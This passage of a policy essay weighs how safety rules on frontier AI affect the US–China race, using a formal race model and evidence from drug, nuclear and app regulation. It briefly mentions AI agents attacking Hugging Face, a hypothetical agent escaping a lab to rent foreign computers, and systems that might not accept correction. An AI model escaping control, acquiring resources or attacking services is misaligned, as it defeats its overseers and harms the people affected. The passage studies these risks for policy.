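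The shortage also limits how many customers a company can serve. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

Nobody can cleanly separate the rule's effect from that of chip access, because no group of Chinese developers has the same chips but is exempt from the rule. Amazon is a rough comparison. It can buy the best chips and needs no Chinese registration to sell to Americans, yet Raschka found its open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier. Differences between companies can evidently matter more than a two-month filing.

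China's experience is some evidence that a country can require a check before release and stay in the race. But it gives little support to the argument that such checks could slow the development of uncontrollable systems, since China's check seems to have allowed fast progress mainly because it caused so little delay.

### A model of the race

The best-known formal treatment of such races is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and builds on it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, which reflects how fast it could work without precautions. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's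 safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to go just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can raise its safety until those two are equal, which happens at

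s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is larger)

Disaster is most likely when the race is close and enmity is high. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the runner-up's capability were only 0.5, the lead would be 0.3 and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent. With the original capabilities and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would be 90 percent.

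More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that information can increase the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race has less reason to cut safety, because doing so might not change whether it wins. The following table gives the average chance of disaster in a race between two teams, with every capability from 0 to μ equally likely.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 1 |
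|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Knowing both capabilities is always worse than knowing neither. But real developers test their own models, so a law that makes them disclose their capabilities moves them from the second row to the third. This doesn't change the danger in the first column, reduces it in the second and increases it in the third. A team that learns it is far ahead can take more safety precautions, while one that learns the race is close cuts back on them. The model therefore shows that disclosing capabilities can be harmful, but not that it generally is.

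The model leaves out a lot, including that real developers release many AI systems instead of racing for one prize, and that they can respond to each other along the way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people in a simplified race where they could respond to each other. Participants based their choices partly on their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about governments and billion-dollar companies, but it suggests that telling a developer it is behind could be risky.

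### Disclosing capabilities or safety practices

A rule that requires developers to disclose their safety practices works differently. If the same two teams, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5, agree to be completely safe, the leader still wins, but there is no disaster. The leader's payoff rises from 0.2 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.1 to 0.5, so both would sign the agreement.

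The runner-up would then be tempted to cheat, because by lowering its safety to just under 0.9 it would win the race and get nearly 0.9 instead of 0.5. The agreement lasts only if the leader can detect this in time to respond. To do so, the leader needs information it can check about what each side does to stay safe, more than it needs a ranking of whose model is best.

This gives lawmakers another reason to have companies publish their safeguards, audit results and incidents but send their most sensitive capability figures privately to a regulator. A figure such as METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up might make a rival hurry.

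But capabilities and safeguards are hard to separate. A company that announces special protections against hacking also tells its rivals that its model can hack. And the public needs some capability figures to judge whether the protections are strong enough. Secrecy in a race also makes a robust public debate about the risks harder, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues.

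### Would rules at home hand the lead to rivals?

The usual objection to strict domestic rules is that countries that adopt them would fall behind less careful ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several programs run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that those willing to abandon safety may develop the technology first.

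How much this matters depends on how long the rule delays developers. California's disclosure law has caused no visible delay, so it can hardly have erased America's lead. But Gould and Bostock estimated that a compulsory 60-day wait would cause a 126-day delay. If the wait bound only American companies and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, that delay would exceed the 93-day lead Raschka measured. Anthropic's 14-day version, with an estimated delay of 37 days, would leave about eight weeks of the lead.

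This complicates the delay argument, because the rules that would delay development most are also the ones rivals could exploit most. The comparison is rough, however, because American companies' private models may be further ahead than their public ones, and Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the American lead too, though they might make China less willing to cooperate.

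One reply is that a lead is worth having only if the leader uses it to improve safety. In the race model, the leader uses its whole advantage this way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a related argument. It describes safe development as keeping a system's capability within the range its developer knows how to handle. Racing raises capability faster and leaves less time for safety research at each level, so a country that races to protect its lead may finish first with a system it can't control. But a country that uses up a three-month lead on safety work can't use it again later.

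Another reply is that China's leaders don't want an uncontrollable system either. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers there have been preparing for the risk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The same article reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

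Some Chinese companies have also begun to act on dangers that registration does not cover. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working attack software before publishing its parameters. Outsiders could not check the company's account until it published the parameters, 11 days after launching the model. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that DeepSeek has since published a policy on systemic risk with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

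This is better evidence than a speech, because weakening a product means giving something up. But both measures concern release, and a government that fears losing control of AI may fear losing the race more. The rivals premise therefore holds for rules that cause little delay, but is doubtful for a long delay imposed by one country alone. A long delay would need the other country's agreement and a way to check its compliance.

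### What disclosure adds to an agreement

If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, an inspector would first need to know where the large groups of chips were. A data center with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the limit. An inspector who examined the center's records every two months could catch a forbidden run before it finished, provided the records were genuine and the developer hadn't spread the work over several sites.

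Domestic disclosure rules could make an international treaty easier to verify. A company that already keeps records of its training runs and admits auditors has fewer new systems to set up when a treaty takes effect. If it makes a false statement to its own government, it may be penalized or reported by whistleblowers. The closest existing rule is the European Union's notice requirement for large models.

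Present rules in China and the United States don't disclose what each country would need to know about the other. An American official who read all 796 entries in China's register would learn which chatbots the Chinese public can use, but not how many chips trained them or what Chinese laboratories were running internally. California's summaries on internal use are confidential, so a Chinese official couldn't read them.

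For now, inspectors under an agreement could verify how much computing power each side uses far more easily than whether its AI systems would accept correction. Each government would also have to let foreign inspectors near computers it may use for military work.

### The incident channel

The two governments have started with something much smaller. According to their statements after the September summit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Economic officials had earlier discussed early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026),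 in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

The channel fits the race model fairly well, since a government can warn of a failure without revealing how capable its best systems are. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai and rented computers in Texas, Chinese officials could call American officials and tell them which accounts to close. The call could also keep the Americans from mistaking the escape for a deliberate attack by China.

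But the channel doesn't delay anyone from building anything, and its usefulness will depend on details the two statements leave open, including what counts as an incident and how soon a government must report it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used their message board for less than a week. If the governments copied California's ordinary 15-day deadline, the warning could arrive after a similar attack was over.

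## What earlier rules delayed: medicines, nuclear power, phone apps

Rules for frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured how much they slow its development. Economists have estimated how some older rules affected the pace of new medicines, nuclear reactors and phone apps. These cases help to test the selectivity premise, because they suggest whether a safety rule delays harmful products more than useful ones.

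### Proof that a medicine works

From 1938, an American company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, much as OpenAI's blueprint would allow a model's release if the testers missed their deadline. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in other countries took for morning sickness. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was too thin, despite intense pressure from the company. By the fall of 1961, foreign officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases eventually developed around the world.

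Congress amended the law in 1962 to make companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained control over how companies tested drugs on people, and they couldn't sell a new drug until the agency approved it.

The best-known estimate of what this did to innovation comes from the economist Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He first had to work out how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. His model assumes that they want a certain number of drug formulas on the market, N*, which rises with the number of prescriptions and with spending on doctors. If they already have N formulas, the number they add in a year is

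k × (N* − N)

In the data for 1948 to 1962, k was about 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The model predicts an average of 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual average was 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

A fall that large could still be good for patients if most of the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had often fooled doctors before 1962, sales of a new drug would have dropped as doctors learned better. But sales held steady over the first four years. Hospitals, whose expert committees should have been harder to fool, bought few of these drugs at first and then doubled the share of their spending that went to them. He concluded that the amendments had kept out both good and bad drugs, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced about the same data. He put the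 net cost to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

If he was right, the selectivity premise did not hold at all for the amendments. But one of his own tests had more mixed results. He used the American Medical Association's published evaluations to identify drugs that might not work, or that were no better than something cheaper. The figures below are his counts divided by the number of years in each period.

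| Rating | New drugs a year, 1960–62 | New drugs a year, 1964–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 21.3 | 12.1 | −43% |
| Doubtful, or no better than a cheaper drug | 5.3 | 1.3 | −76% |

On these figures, the amendments were somewhat selective against doubtful drugs, but they still kept a larger number of effective drugs than doubtful ones from patients. The numbers are small, and the association had rated 72 percent of the earlier drugs and 83 percent of the later ones, which could distort the comparison.

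### What later research changed

The FDA and outside experts also reviewed the drugs that the agency had approved for safety alone. The FDA reports that about a third of those approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. The review included combinations of old drugs, whereas Peltzman mostly studied new chemicals, so its results don't directly contradict his. But they do cast doubt on his use of steady sales as a sign of quality, because many patients get better anyway and credit the drug.

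The review was also slow. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on two hormone tablets in May 2026, more than 63 years after the amendments. A few cases are still open, and those drugs may stay on the market in the meantime. A regulator is in a much weaker position when it has to remove a product from sale than when it has not yet approved it.

Another criticism is that Peltzman's method attributes the effects of other changes in 1962 to regulation. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed out that thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required, that better science had made safety tests more expensive, and that researchers might have used up the easiest discoveries.

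To separate the causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which had the same scare and science but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If Britain's threefold fall reflects everything except the amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two in America. A fuller statistical analysis gave a factor of 2.3, so the amendments more than doubled the average cost of developing a new drug. The estimate is probably a little low, because Britain was tightening its own rules and British companies also designed drugs for American buyers.

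The delay came mainly from requiring proof before sale. According to Grabowski and colleagues' admittedly crude figures, the FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. The trials before an application also grew longer. *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner* (Dranove, 1994) reports that the average time from a drug's first patent application to its approval eventually rose from 3.5 years to 13.5. However, important drugs reached the market faster than minor ones, so earlier studies had probably overstated the harm from the delay.

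Officials can encourage this kind of sorting. A later FDA program gives companies extra guidance on drugs that look like major advances. *Speeding the Development and Approval of Breakthrough Drugs*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, found that the program cut clinical development time by nearly a quarter with no evidence of reduced safety. So at least some of the usual delay was not protecting patients.

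It is less clear that the 1962 amendments were good at stopping drugs like thalidomide. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who think the new safety tests might have missed the danger as well. The strain of rodent that would have revealed the danger was not in common use, and a typical trial was too small. A cautious official had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law.

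### The people who wait

Patients who die while a good drug is under review are victims of the rule, but they are harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug. Companies also respond to delay. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, finds that each extra two and a half months of review is associated with about one fewer drug in development for a disease. This is only a correlation, and it may arise partly because some diseases are hard both to treat and to run trials on.

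Delaying useful AI systems would do the same kind of harm. Suppose a rule delays by six months a system that would save 100,000 lives a year. In those six months, 50,000 people die whom the system would have saved. If the delay also lowers the chance of an accident that would kill a billion people by one in ten thousand, it prevents 100,000 deaths on average and is worth it. If it lowers the chance by only one in a hundred thousand, it prevents 10,000 deaths on average, which is too few to justify the delay.

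Results like Peltzman's therefore can't settle the question for AI. He weighed useful drugs against money wasted on useless ones, and warned that his analysis did not suit unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. In separate work, he found that including those drugs made the amendments look worse. The case for delaying an uncontrollable system depends almost entirely on a rare and enormous harm, which may not appear in twenty years of sales figures.

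### Two licenses for a reactor

In the 1970s an American utility needed one federal license to start building a nuclear plant and another to run it. Opponents could challenge both at public hearings and then in court. In 1971 a federal court ruled that regulators had to examine each plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly, which delayed licenses while regulators rewrote their procedures.

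Regulators could also change the safety requirements between the two licenses, and builders then had to redo finished work. After a worker's candle started a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, new rules made utilities separate or shield cables in existing plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and ordered many more changes.

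Reactors that opened around 1970 typically took five or six years to build, while many that opened in the late 1980s took about twelve. Builders finished the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire in 1986, but it did not get its full license until 1990, largely because of a dispute over how to evacuate people nearby. At 10 percent interest, a four-year delay adds 46 percent to a company's debt on a finished plant.

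Regulation was only one cause of the delays in building nuclear plants. Interest rates and inflation were high, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so some utilities put off plants they no longer needed. Companies were also building larger reactors before they had learned much from the smaller ones, and few plants were alike.

Some researchers compare many plants statistically, allow for size, builder and date, and treat the unexplained rise in cost as the effect of regulation. This method has the same weakness as Peltzman's study of medicines, because it counts any cause the researcher leaves out as regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues instead went through the cost accounts item by item in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). They found that indirect expenses, such as supervising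 the workforce, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled by 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. Even this method can't fully separate the causes, since a rule that forces a redesign also keeps supervisors on site for longer.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that construction costs rose much less in many other countries than in the United States, and fell in some. So reactors need not become more expensive as they become safer, although those countries also differed from the United States in how they financed and standardized their plants.

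The American system was not very selective about which reactors it delayed. Redesigns made reactors safer, and the plants that most needed changes presumably waited longest for them. But lawsuits and hearings delayed the reactors with the most determined opponents, which weren't necessarily the most dangerous. Meanwhile, utilities burned more coal, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. A rule that delays one technology can be harmful if people turn to something worse.

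### Apps that disappeared

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires app developers to ask people's permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising. It also lets users see, correct and erase the data a developer holds about them. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine, but the regulation does not require approval before an app goes on sale.

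Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and report that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that in the long run the law reduced both app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it) by about a third. The estimate doesn't count the benefits of better privacy.

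Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study lacked a control condition and a key variable, and so probably overestimated how many apps the GDPR drove out. A control would be a set of similar apps that the law did not affect. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an app disappeared because of the law, because Google removed it, or because its developer lost interest.

The law mostly caused apps to be lost rather than delayed, because of paperwork and the fear of fines. If complying takes $1,000 worth of a developer's time, a student whose app earns $200 a year will take it down, while a company whose app earns $2 million will hardly notice. Something similar may have happened with medicines. Peltzman found that important new drugs after 1962 went into markets almost twice as large on average than before, presumably because small markets no longer repaid the cost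 of the tests.

The GDPR's effect on an app therefore depended partly on the app's revenue. In principle, it also depended on how much personal data the app collected, as intended, because an app that collected none had little to comply with. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022) reports that apps became less intrusive. But a large company could afford to ask for permission and keep running an intrusive app. Privacy regulators held up Google's chatbot Bard for only about a month.

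### When it is right to wait

These studies estimate the losses from delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider when delay is worth those losses. In their model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but it becomes less likely with each year that passes without one.

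In a simplified case where the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the sector's gain this year, which is the output of the new technology minus that of the old. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The square brackets contain the present value of what a sector that could not switch back would lose from then on. δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

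In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched are stuck, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and ρ is 4 percent. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent. With these numbers, the formula gives the following waits.

| Yearly damage after a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
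|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sector's output | 18 years | 9 years |
| Three times its output | 35 years | 48 years |
| Five times its output | 43 years | 59 years |

The paper's most surprising result is that society should wait longer to switch to a faster-growing technology if the damage would be large, even though faster growth is a reason to switch sooner if the damage would be small. The longer wait is partly because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth also makes the damage grow faster. Waiting also gives up relatively little when the growth rate is nearly as high as the discount rate, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and society still gets them.

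Without regulation, companies would switch to the new technology too early because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. A tax could correct this if officials set a different rate for each sector. A single rate would delay sectors according to how much the companies themselves stood to lose, which may not match the harm to society. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from disinformation while democracy suffers. If officials can't set separate rates, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record, and let other sectors decide whether to use it.

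### What the result assumes

The waits in the table depend on some strong assumptions. They assume, for example, that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. If people discover the harms mainly through use, early experiments in a few sectors become more valuable. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, and add that faster adoption can be right if regulation or something else prevents misuse. A delay would then be more valuable if people used it to find a way to prevent misuse, as supporters of delay hope they will.

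The model also assumes that a single planner decides for the whole economy and that no other country takes the lead while the planner waits. The calculation works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, so the model can't describe the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from recursive self-improvement. Its disasters cause economic losses but don't wipe out humanity. Acemoglu and Lensman note that a risk to human existence may need a different treatment, and say that their conclusions "should be interpreted with caution".

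The model's most important assumption for uncontrollable systems is that the technology keeps improving at the same rate while sectors wait to use it. The model therefore supports delaying adoption, such as having a bank wait before it hands its accounts to AI agents, but it doesn't address whether to delay development. Keeping a system out of banks and hospitals would not prevent it from escaping its developer's computers, though it might limit the damage.

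### How frontier AI differs

Averages over many small firms are a poor guide to how rules would affect the few frontier AI developers. Thousands of people develop phone apps, and dozens of companies were introducing drugs in the 1960s, so economists could measure how many fewer products appeared. The frontier developers can all afford a million-dollar audit, so a compliance cost that drove out a third of apps might not drive out any of these companies. But if even one stopped, or waited six months, the pace of the whole field could change.

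Frontier models also have much shorter lives than drugs or reactors. A company can sell the same molecule for decades, so it can survive a 27-month review. At Moonshot's recent pace of a new version in three months, a developer would produce nine models in that time, and hardly anybody would want the first by the time a regulator approved it. A review that long would effectively ban release, and even a two-month review would take up much of a model's commercial life. The evidence about a model also goes out of date faster, since a drug doesn't change after its trials.

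The comparison with AI is weakest for harm that comes before any sale. A reactor with no fuel can't melt down, and a drug that stays in the laboratory can't hurt a patient. Thalidomide was a partial exception. While the FDA was still considering the application, the company that wanted to sell the drug gave it to nearly 20,000 Americans, some of them pregnant, and the agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States. Congress responded by giving the FDA power over tests on people as well as sales. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a rule requiring developers to get permission before their own staff use a new model, but the proposals to copy drug or aviation regulation mostly focus on release.

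An AI company also has less reason to hurry through a review than a drug company or a utility does. A drug earns nothing until the FDA approves it, and a utility keeps paying interest on a finished reactor that it can't run without a license, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.
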